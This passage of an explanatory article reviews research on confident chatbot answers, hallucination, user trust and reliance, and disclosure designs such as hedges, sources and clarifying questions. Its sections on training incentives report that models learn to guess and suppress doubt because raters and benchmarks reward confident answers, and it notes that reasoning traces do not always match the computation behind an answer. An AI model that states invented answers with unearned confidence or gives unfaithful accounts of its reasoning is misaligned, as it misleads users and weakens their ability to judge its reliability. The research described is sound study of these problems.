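# Confident chatbot answers, user trust and the effects of disclosure

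## Trust, reliance and how experiments measure them

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are systems that have learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Someone who asks when applications for a grant close will usually get a declarative answer, such as "Applications close on Friday." It gives the date as fact, without expressing doubt or suggesting that the question could have meant a different grant or year. The answer may well be right, but a wrong one would usually look much the same.

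Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and machine learning study how confident chatbot answers affect the people who read them, and whether disclosure helps. Disclosure is the general term for telling readers more, whether through a hedge (a phrase like "I'm not sure, but"), a link to a source, a warning under the chat box or a lesson in how the software works. Much of the vocabulary predates chatbots and comes from studies of how people work with automated machinery. The experiments borrow their basic design from research on how people take advice from each other.

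### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model builds its answer one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's guesses are largely random. After millions of sentences, it gets better at predicting likely continuations, such as "right", "around" or "back". To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The choice of token is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

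Developers train a model in two broad stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pre-training, the model processes a vast amount of text and absorbs patterns from it, including facts. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. The product people use adds a chat window and often a web search. When a search runs, the software fetches documents and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model then has better material, but it still composes the answer token by token and can misstate what the documents say.

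Language models can plan ahead even though they write one word at a time, but planning doesn't make what they write true. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the inner workings of one of the company's Claude models and found that, when it wrote a rhyming couplet, it settled on candidate rhymes before starting the second line.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's date of birth and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave the 3rd of July, the 15th of June and the 1st of January. The real date is in autumn. Each reply looked like a correct one because the model had seen many birthdays and learned the form they take. A particular person's date of birth follows no pattern, so the model can only learn it as a separate fact, which may appear in the training text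 only once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues derive a mathematical bound from this. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The argument also covers models that search or reason before they answer.

Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism inside Claude. By default, the model declines to answer a question for lack of information, but a signal that marks a name as familiar switches this default off. The signal can fire even when the model knows nothing about the person beyond the name, and the model then invents a plausible answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models state such inventions in the same fluent and often confident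 language as everything else, which makes the errors hard to spot.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Much of the research in this area still uses their definition. Researchers usually measure trust by asking users about it. In *Verification Without Distrust*, for example, Pyae (2026) had chatbot users rate their agreement with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" on a five-point scale.

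Reliance is what a person does with an answer, such as adopting it as their own or acting on it. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, classifies reliance by whether the output is good or bad and whether the person adopts or rejects it. Adopting a bad output is overreliance, and rejecting a good one is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means adopting good outputs and rejecting bad ones. Overreliance gets most of the attention, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and potentially just as harmful. For example, a patient who ignores correct advice to see a doctor is no better off than one who follows bad advice to stay at home.

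Trust and reliance often move together, but people also use answers they don't much trust, because they are in a hurry or find checking tedious. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. Pyae found practically no correlation (0.01) between stated trust and stated checking among 153 frequent users. Pyae's figures come from single survey questions put mostly to students, so they don't establish how closely the two are linked in general, but they are reason enough not to treat questionnaire answers as a measure of behaviour.

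Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they feel 70% sure about are right. The term applies to both a model's stated confidence and a user's felt confidence. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. For example, a person who calls coin tosses and claims to be 50% sure each time is perfectly calibrated, but predicts the tosses no better than chance.

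### The usual experiment

Participants answer questions whose answers the researchers know. Some participants see a chatbot's plain advice, others see the same advice with a hedge or a warning, and another group may get no advice. The researchers make sure that some of the advice is wrong. They assign people to groups at random, so any difference between the groups comes from either chance or what each group saw.

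Many studies have people answer the same question twice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) used logic questions from the American law-school admission test and photographs of jars full of beans. Participants answered alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers deliberately supplied right and wrong advice equally often, so the error rate does not measure GPT-4o's accuracy.

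In the two-step design, participants answer a question before they see the chatbot's advice, then give a final answer. If a participant picks option A, the chatbot recommends A, and the participant stays with A, researchers can't tell whether the advice had any effect. Bo and colleagues therefore measure reliance only when the advice contradicts the first answer. The two-step design may understate overreliance in everyday use, because people who have already worked on a problem are more engaged than people who go straight to the chatbot.

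What do researchers record? The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. For numerical questions there is the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

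A person who first guesses 200 beans, sees advice of 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Most studies also score accuracy, and many ask participants how confident they are, sometimes before and after the advice to see whether they grow surer of wrong answers. Checking is harder to measure. Researchers can log follow-up questions and clicks on sources, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) sorts users' next messages in real conversations into accepting, checking and challenging, but its records don't show whether someone looked the answer up in another browser tab.

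Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Twenty of the studies had designs with two or more steps. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, which can't separate overreliance from underreliance. Thirteen measured overreliance directly and eight measured underreliance, while about ten used newer measures of how often people switch to correct advice and resist wrong advice. The studies averaged about 309 participants, who were lay people or paid online workers in 20 of the 22, and about a third of the studies simulated the AI. The choices of participants with a few cents of bonus at stake are only a rough guide to how someone would decide whether to take a pill.

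Even a good measure of reliance is incomplete. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that outcomes alone don't distinguish a person who weighs an answer before accepting it from one who accepts it blindly. Ibrahim and colleagues worry more broadly that the standard design suits a single piece of advice that is either right or wrong. Real conversations go back and forth, and a long answer can be partly right and partly wrong, so results from yes/no questions may apply only partly to such conversations.

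### An invented example with 100 answers

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Anyone who rejects an answer gives the opposite one, which earns a point if the chatbot was wrong and loses a point if it was right.

A person who follows every answer scores 80. A second person has heard that chatbots make mistakes and rejects a fifth of the answers at random. This person loses 16 points by rejecting 16 of the 80 right answers and gains 4 by rejecting 4 of the 20 wrong ones, for a score of 68. A third person has some ability to tell good answers from bad, and rejects 5% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. This person loses 4 points and gains 10, for a score of 86.

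| What the person does | Score if 80 answers are right | Score if 50 answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every answer | 80 | 50 |
| Rejects a fifth at random | 64 + 4 = 68 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| Rejects 5% of right answers and half of wrong ones | 76 + 10 = 86 | 47.5 + 25 = 72.5 |

The second person is the most sceptical of the three, rejecting 20 answers to the third person's 14, but does worst, which shows that less trust does not necessarily mean better judgment. The second person does accept fewer wrong answers than the first, 16 rather than all 20, and a study that reported only this drop in overreliance would count it as a success.

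The right-hand column repeats the exercise with a chatbot that is right half the time, as in many experiments. Here, random rejection doesn't change the expected score. If a share *a* of the answers is right and a person rejects a share *q* of them at random, the expected share of correct final answers is *a* − *q*(2*a* − 1). The second term is zero when *a* is one half. When most of the advice is wrong, random rejection helps. With 20 right answers out of 100, rejecting a fifth at random raises the expected score from 20 to 32. So a warning that only makes people more suspicious could look useful in one experiment and harmless in another, yet reduce accuracy in ordinary use, where most answers are right.

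How often people follow advice is a poor measure of how well they do. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the probability of following advice from the ability to tell cases apart.

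Bo and colleagues measure the second of these by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often. In the invented example, the random rejecter gets 80% ÷ 80% = 1 and the discerning one gets 95% ÷ 50% = 1.9. Each value is the same in both columns of the table, so the ratio is safer than a raw score for comparing studies that used different shares of wrong advice. The ratio could still vary with that share, because people may behave differently once they notice how often a chatbot fails.

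### Kinds of disclosure

Studies of disclosure test quite different things under that one name. There are seven main kinds:

- Identity: a label that tells the reader an AI system wrote the text.
- General warning: a standing notice about errors. OpenAI, for one, has told users that ChatGPT will "occasionally make up facts".
- Confidence: a hedge in the answer itself, or a confidence indicator beside it, such as a percentage or a colour. Bo and colleagues highlighted in red the words to which the model had given a low probability.
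- Source: a link to the agency notice that sets the deadline. Biswas and Lin distinguish this from a phrase like "according to the official notice", which sounds like evidence but gives the reader nothing to open.
- Reasoning: the intermediate text that some models produce before the final answer, known as a reasoning trace. In one riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the trace runs through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before the model settles on a coffee bean. Anthropic's researchers found that such text doesn't always match the computation that produced the answer.
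- The system's instructions: the standing text that a company gives its chatbot ahead of any question. A shop might publish the line that tells its chatbot to recommend the shop's own products first.
- General explanation: an account of how the text comes about, like OpenAI's page on predicting one word at a time.

Confidence, sources and reasoning can differ from one answer to the next, so in principle they can help a reader pick out the wrong answers. An identity label, a standing warning or a general explanation is the same beside a right answer as beside a wrong one, and so, usually, are the instructions. These can still help if they prompt people to check answers or teach them which kinds of question a chatbot tends to get wrong. If they only lower trust in every answer, people end up like the second person in the example, who scored 68.

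## The argument that a plain answer hides an interpretation

A confidence score or a link to a source helps a reader judge whether an answer is right. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that plain answers cause another problem, even when everything in them is true. Most questions leave something open, and a definite answer has to settle it. A reader who sees only the answer may not realise that anything was left open.

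Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *One vs. Many*, though to make a different point. When asked which country has the highest life expectancy, ChatGPT sometimes answered "Japan" and sometimes "Hong Kong". Lee and colleagues count "Hong Kong" as correct for 2023. But Hong Kong is a territory of China, so the correct answer is different if the person asking meant sovereign states.

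The argument runs in four steps:

1. Many questions have more than one reasonable reading.
2. A definite answer depends on one of those readings. It also depends on which period and places it covers, which sources it follows and what standard it applies.
3. A declarative answer in a clean chat window shows none of these choices.
4. Readers therefore take the answer for a fact that the chatbot has found, and don't realise that another reading would have led to another answer.

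"Choice" is a loose word here, because the model may just produce the framing most common in its training text. Any definite answer still depends on some reading of the question, even if nobody chose that reading deliberately.

### Was the Treaty of Versailles too harsh on Germany?

The treaty set the terms of peace with Germany in 1919, after the First World War. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it was too harsh and gets this invented reply:

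> Yes. The treaty made Germany accept the blame for the war, took away about a tenth of its people and demanded reparations it could not afford. The resentment and hardship that followed helped bring Hitler to power.

Plenty of school textbooks have said much the same. Still, the reply makes at least six choices without mentioning them.

| What the question leaves open | What the reply goes with | A reasonable alternative |
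|---|---|---|
| The meaning of "too harsh" | More than Germany could pay, and more than was wise | More than Germany deserved |
| Who "Germany" is | The nation as a whole | The new republic, whose leaders had not started the war |
| Which terms count | What the Allies demanded | What Germany actually paid before reparations all but ended in 1932 |
| Which sources to follow | Critics such as the economist John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1919 that Germany could not pay | Later historians such as Sally Marks, who argued that it could have paid much more than it did |
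| What to compare the treaty with | Nothing | The treaty of March 1918, in which Germany took far more land and people from Russia |
| Whether hindsight is fair | Yes, since Hitler's rise counts against the treaty | No, since the negotiators could not have foreseen it |

Even the phrase "accept the blame" is an interpretation. Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles made Germany accept responsibility for the loss and damage caused by the war. The article does not contain the word "guilt", and the treaties with Austria and Hungary had similar clauses.

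Someone who wanted to know whether the terms were fair has instead received a "yes" that is mostly about whether Germany could pay and what happened later. Other choices from the table could have led to a "no" with equally good evidence.

Chatbots often set out both sides of a dispute this famous. The argument is stronger when a question doesn't look contested, as with life expectancy, because the reader has no reason to suspect a second answer.

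### Easy to see through, hard to see into

Why wouldn't a reader stop and wonder? Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, offer an explanation that turns on three meanings of "transparency":

- Reflective transparency means that people can see how a system works, including what data it learned from and why it produced a particular output.
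- Phenomenological transparency means that a tool drops out of its user's attention. A skilled carpenter thinks about the nail and hardly notices the hammer.
- Informational transparency means that the user understands the output without effort.

Chatbots have very little reflective transparency, but their simple windows and clear prose make them highly transparent in the other two ways. Heersmink and colleagues argue that this combination keeps a conversation flowing and encourages trust that the chatbot may not have earned. The flow breaks only when the user notices something odd. In March 2023, ChatGPT told one of the researchers that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815. A reader who doesn't know that Leonardo died in 1519 has no reason to question that date.

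They add that the answers look like testimony, the philosophical term for one person telling another that something is so. Some philosophers hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it, while others think we need positive grounds, such as signs that the speaker is competent. A chatbot's answer can pass either test too easily, because it is clear and articulate even when it is wrong.

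This account is partly out of date because the ChatGPT of 2023 could not search the web and gave no usable references, whereas current products often search and link to what they find. Links make the evidence easier to check, but they don't show how the chatbot interpreted the question. Heersmink and colleagues also didn't test experimentally whether smooth conversation causes misplaced trust. They acknowledge that their proposed remedies, which include showing sources and confidence scores, would interrupt the flow that makes chatbots pleasant to use.

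### Interpretive misplacement

Heersmink and colleagues worry mainly about false answers. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, is also concerned with answers that may contain no false statements. Razeghi is a computer scientist at Harvard who draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. Razeghi uses the term "interpretive misplacement" for treating a fluent output as settled meaning when nothing states the interpretive frame behind it, presents rival readings or shows which passages support it. A summary of a court case that leaves out the dissenting judges' opinions would encourage this mistake, as would a literature review that plays down a controversy.

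Razeghi proposes a remedy for each omission. First, a system should declare its scope. A legal assistant could state on screen that it covers only American federal appeal cases after a certain date and interprets statutes mainly by their wording. Users could then inspect these settings, dispute them or switch to another jurisdiction. Second, the system should offer contrasting readings for open questions. Razeghi gives the example of showing three interpretations of a Shakespeare sonnet side by side: one about love and beauty, one about power and gender, and one that doubts whether the poem has a fixed meaning. Third, important claims should link to the exact passages that support them.

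Applied to Versailles, the first two proposals might produce something like this:

> It depends on what you mean by "too harsh". Historians disagree about whether Germany could have paid. Keynes thought it couldn't, while Marks argued that it could have paid much more than it did. The terms were mild compared with what Germany had taken from Russia a year earlier.

The new version is about as long as the original reply, but it leaves the reader with something to decide. It also shows a limit of the proposal, because no answer can declare every choice behind it. This one gives two readings but leaves out other questions, such as whether Germany deserved the terms. Razeghi's rule is that a system should flag a question as open when the evidence doesn't favour a single reading without extra assumptions, but applying the rule also takes interpretation.

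A longer answer doesn't solve the problem either. Razeghi warns of "false transparency", in which a long rationale looks open but gives the reader no way to test its assumptions or evidence. Razeghi's case for these designs is conceptual, and the paper doesn't report whether they change what readers do.

### Epistemia and its critics

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) contrasts chatbots with search engines. A search engine returns a list of documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot merges many sources into one text that is ready to use. The paper argues that this leads to "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it. It holds that Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, because the harm lies in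 skipping the evaluation.

They trace the problem to the model itself, which they say only continues text in likely ways, whereas people perceive the world, remember events, pursue goals, reason about causes and notice their own uncertainty. Their argument is weakest on uncertainty. They write that language models "lack metacognition entirely" and cannot withhold judgment. But Anthropic's researchers found that Claude declines by default to answer questions about unfamiliar names, although the mechanism sometimes misfires. A model has to produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know", and experiments have tested how people respond to such replies.

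Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but reject the explanation. They object that the comparison is lopsided because it includes a person's body, history, and the colleagues and institutions that catch mistakes, but leaves out the search tools, interface and human reviewers that usually surround a model. People on their own also mistake correlations for causes and misjudge how sure they should be. Human knowledge is reliable largely because of records, replication and criticism, and instruments can contribute to it without understanding anything, as telescopes do in astronomy.

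Cabitza and Colombo describe two doctors who use the same model, one through a general chatbot and the other through a different system. The second doctor has far more to check the answer against. That system retrieves passages from an accredited clinical guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict and requires the doctor to sign off each claim before it enters the patient's record.

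Cabitza and Colombo attribute much of the trouble to presentation. They use the term "eikotic closure", from the Greek word for "plausible", for an interface that makes a merely plausible answer look final. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discuss search tools and human review, but regard them as partial remedies that can even make an answer more persuasive than it should be. The disagreement matters for chatbot design because, if Cabitza and Colombo are right, a better interface can improve the resulting judgments. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed and varying the interface.

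### Don't encyclopedias and experts do the same?

If hidden interpretation is a fault, it predates chatbots. An encyclopedia entry on Versailles also has a scope and a standard, usually unstated, and so does a history teacher's one-sentence answer to a pupil. Search engines had begun to give single answers before chatbots arrived. When Heersmink and colleagues asked Google about the *Mona Lisa*, a box on the results page showed only "1503".

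Heersmink and colleagues take up a version of this objection. Laypeople can't follow an expert's methods in detail, but they can ask whether other experts agree, how often this one has been right, and whether money or ideology might be involved. Readers of Wikipedia can follow a citation and look up who wrote the source. Such checks are harder to make with a chatbot, because its reliability varies by topic in ways users can't see, while its tone stays much the same.

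Chatbots differ from older sources in degree, and some of the difference favours the chatbot. A reader can ask a chatbot for the opposing view and get it in seconds, which isn't possible with a printed encyclopedia. The objection therefore narrows the argument to two ways chatbots could be worse than older sources. They may give fewer clues about where an answer comes from, and one answer may replace several documents that might have disagreed with each other. Both points depend on the product and on what people would otherwise have read.

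### Which parts can be tested

The claim that an answer to an open question depends on an interpretation is conceptual, so analysis can establish it without an experiment, as with Versailles. Whether it is bad to accept a true answer without evaluating it is a question of values. Someone who looks up a train time and catches the train has lost nothing obvious, and an experiment that counts mistakes would show no harm.

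The fourth step is a psychological claim that a reader who gets a flat answer will think the matter closed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues support it with older research on people, including a mock trial in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from chatbots, in a study where people evaluated answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass. However, the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so it's hard to say what caused the shift.

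A direct test would give some readers the flat paragraph on Versailles and others the version that starts with "It depends". The researchers could then ask readers whether a well-informed person might disagree, and record who looks for more information. The two experiments below test related designs, but on tasks where the researchers could define what counted as a mistake.

### Chatbots that ask before they answer

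An obvious way to deal with an ambiguous question is to ask the user what it means. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how such clarifying questions affect the way people treat the answer that follows. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their replies.

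Each scenario listed firm requirements, and two of the three recommendations broke one of them. In the lock scenario, the lock had to be installed within a week. A participant who said they would rather fit it themselves might get a plan that let them do so but had the lock arriving in two weeks. The requirements stayed on screen, so anyone could spot the mistake by comparing the plan with them.

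| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Wrong answers whose mistake the participant named | 38% | 30% |

With the questions, acceptance of right and wrong answers rose by similar amounts. Participants accepted right answers at about 1.6 times the rate of wrong ones without the questions and 1.5 times with them, so they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

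Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. Participants who weren't asked questions got recommendations based on randomly chosen preferences, so more of them asked for changes simply because they wanted something else. They also named 38% of the mistakes, compared with 30% among participants who were asked questions, but that difference could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence of reduced scrutiny within the group that answered questions. They named 37% of the mistakes in parts of the plan that the chatbot hadn't asked about, but only 23% in parts that it had. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people consider a topic settled once the chatbot has asked about it, or that they read advice less carefully when it is tailored to a wish they stated. The study's design can't separate these two explanations.

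The groups differed significantly in behaviour but not in their ratings of general trust. People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. Most of them also agreed that the questions had made them trust the final answer more, though the comparison of trust ratings doesn't support this.

These were questions about personal taste, and nobody had to use the lock or live in the flat. A question such as "Do you mean unfair, or unaffordable?" might make a reader more alert to other meanings. It might also suggest that the chatbot has resolved every ambiguity, when it has addressed only one of six.

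### Several answers side by side

Showing more than one answer is another way to reopen a question. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, 252 people read one, two or three passages on which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The researchers had adapted the passages from the output of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched in 2022. Some passages gave the United Kingdom as the answer, which the researchers treated as correct, and others gave Germany. Participants named a country before reading, then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's ability.

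Conflicting passages lowered ratings of the AI. They also raised scores on the three questions once the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many passages were correct. The gain appeared with two passages but not with three. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider" the information. However, the score measures more than reading comprehension, because one of the three questions asked for the main answer.

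Lee and colleagues also counted how many people dropped their first answer for the AI's. When people saw a single passage or several that agreed, 36 of 38 gave up a wrong answer for the right one, and 18 of 19 gave up a right answer for a wrong one. When three passages split two to one, 27 of 38 people switched from a wrong answer to a correct majority (71%), and 11 of 16 switched from a right answer to a wrong majority (69%). The groups are small, but disagreement seemed to make people follow the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, with little sign that it helped them tell which.

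*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports similar results from a later experiment with advice from several AI systems. People switched to correct advice more often when the systems agreed, and kept their own correct answers more often when the systems disagreed. Disagreement did not necessarily make their final decisions more accurate. Contradictions within a single answer may help more, since *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

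When answers differ, readers can infer that at least one of them is wrong or rests on a different reading, but not which one. Some of the people who saw three passages in Lee and colleagues' experiment went by how many passages gave each answer. One felt confident about Germany, the wrong answer, because it appeared in two of the three.

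## How sure the model is and how sure people think it is

When people give conflicting answers, how sure each person sounds is a useful clue to which answer is right. Chatbots seldom say how sure they are. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from 2023, including versions of GPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA-2. When the prompt contained only the question, at most 5% of the answers included any phrase expressing doubt or certainty.

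Asking the models to state how certain they were raised the figure to about 65%. Even then, phrases of certainty were more common than phrases of doubt. Answers that sounded certain were right 53% of the time and answers that sounded doubtful 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, but nearly half of the answers that sounded certain were wrong.

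Newer models have replaced all nine. The study also looked for the causes, though, and those may have outlasted the models.

### Raters mark down doubt

Post-training is part of the explanation. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

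Zhou and colleagues used a publicly available reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers began. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers beginning with phrases like "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and doubtful ones scored −1.86. Training a chatbot on such scores would discourage hedging, but would do little to encourage adding "I'm certain".

The human ratings used to train the reward model also show a preference against doubt, but only a slight one. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters may have had good reasons, since a hedged answer often comes from a writer who knows less. The reward model's scores are better evidence of a bias against doubt itself, because the researchers varied the phrase while keeping the kind of question the same. They also found that models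 trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than doubt, while earlier versions of the same models did the opposite.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Raters' tastes may explain why a chatbot leaves out "I'm not sure", but an unsure model could also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead because of the tests on which developers compete. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average than declining, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of a tenth of a point.

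Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that always guesses scores higher, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version will keep that one.

When a test penalizes wrong answers, guessing raises a model's average score only if the model is confident enough. If a wrong answer loses *c* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. That is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule so that a model can adjust to it.

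On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, was slightly lower.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it isn't evidence of how much developers train for these scores. A company that cared about wrong answers could accept a slightly lower leaderboard rank. Developers evidently have some control over how often their models guess, since current models differ so much in this.

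### From 4% to 59%

The evidence for those differences comes from a test run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, and the current version has 3,000. It calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

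hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. (Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.) In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. When Astra doesn't get a question right, it has usually given a wrong answer, while the two Gemini models have nearly always declined to answer.

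Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. These two shares can differ widely, as they do for the leader on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At its maximum setting, it answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. So it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate must be around 12 ÷ 21, or 57%, but only about one in eight of its definite answers is wrong.

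A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

The term "hallucination rate" also covers quite different measures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 2–4% by OpenAI's own measure and 51% on AA-Omniscience. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary reader will get a false answer. AA-Omniscience uses difficult questions to test what a model has stored from training, while chatbots in daily use get many easy questions and can often search the web.

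A model can have a lower hallucination rate without being less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was at least as accurate, on the question set in use that September. The firm now counts a low hallucination rate in its overall ranking. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this makes up 5% of the total score, and accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10%.

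### Taking certainty as a sign of knowledge

When readers can't check a speaker's knowledge, they assume that someone who sounds sure probably knows. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and usually works.

It is reasonable for people to treat each other's confidence as a sign of accuracy. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) cite earlier research showing that people tend to be more confident when they are more likely to be right. And groups make better decisions than individuals only when their members share how confident they are. But confidence is a useful sign only if it rises and falls with the speaker's knowledge.

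In a study by Zhou and colleagues, people treated answers that expressed neither certainty nor doubt as if they were certain. The study showed 25 Americans hard questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "The answer is". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident or plain, and about 10% of the time when it was doubtful.

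Participants in this task never saw the answer, so they had little besides the phrase to judge by. The task measures how people interpret the wording, and probably overstates how much the wording matters when people can read a whole answer.

The researchers then turned the task into a game of 50 rounds, with full answers and feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Each version had 25 new participants:

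| How the AI used its phrases | Good decisions in the rounds with misleading phrases | Good decisions in the other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always confident when right and doubtful when wrong | – | 97% |
| Confident about five wrong answers early on | 76% | 86% |
| Doubtful about five right answers early on | 66% | 98% |

Misplaced doubt did more harm at first, but people recovered once the phrases became reliable. People who had seen misplaced certainty did not fully recover within the 50 rounds. They also began to rely more often on answers phrased with doubt, all of which were wrong, as if they no longer believed the phrases at all. The groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, hedges seem to help people much less after a chatbot has been confidently wrong.

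### Reading the model's own confidence

A model that sounds equally sure of everything may still contain information about which answers are doubtful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) extracted that information and compared it with what people believed.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as its next token and scaled them to add up to 1. If the scaled probability for C was 0.46, the model's confidence in C was 46%. For trivia questions with short answers, they had the model answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true". "Confidence" here means only these probabilities, which chatbots don't normally display.

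The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the number, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 supplied the multiple-choice answers, and a small version of GPT-4o supplied the trivia answers. About 40 people judged each model, on 40 questions apiece.

Two measures allow a comparison between the model's confidence and people's. Expected calibration error captures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, so that answers rated around 90% go together, and compare each group's average confidence with the share that was right:

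calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

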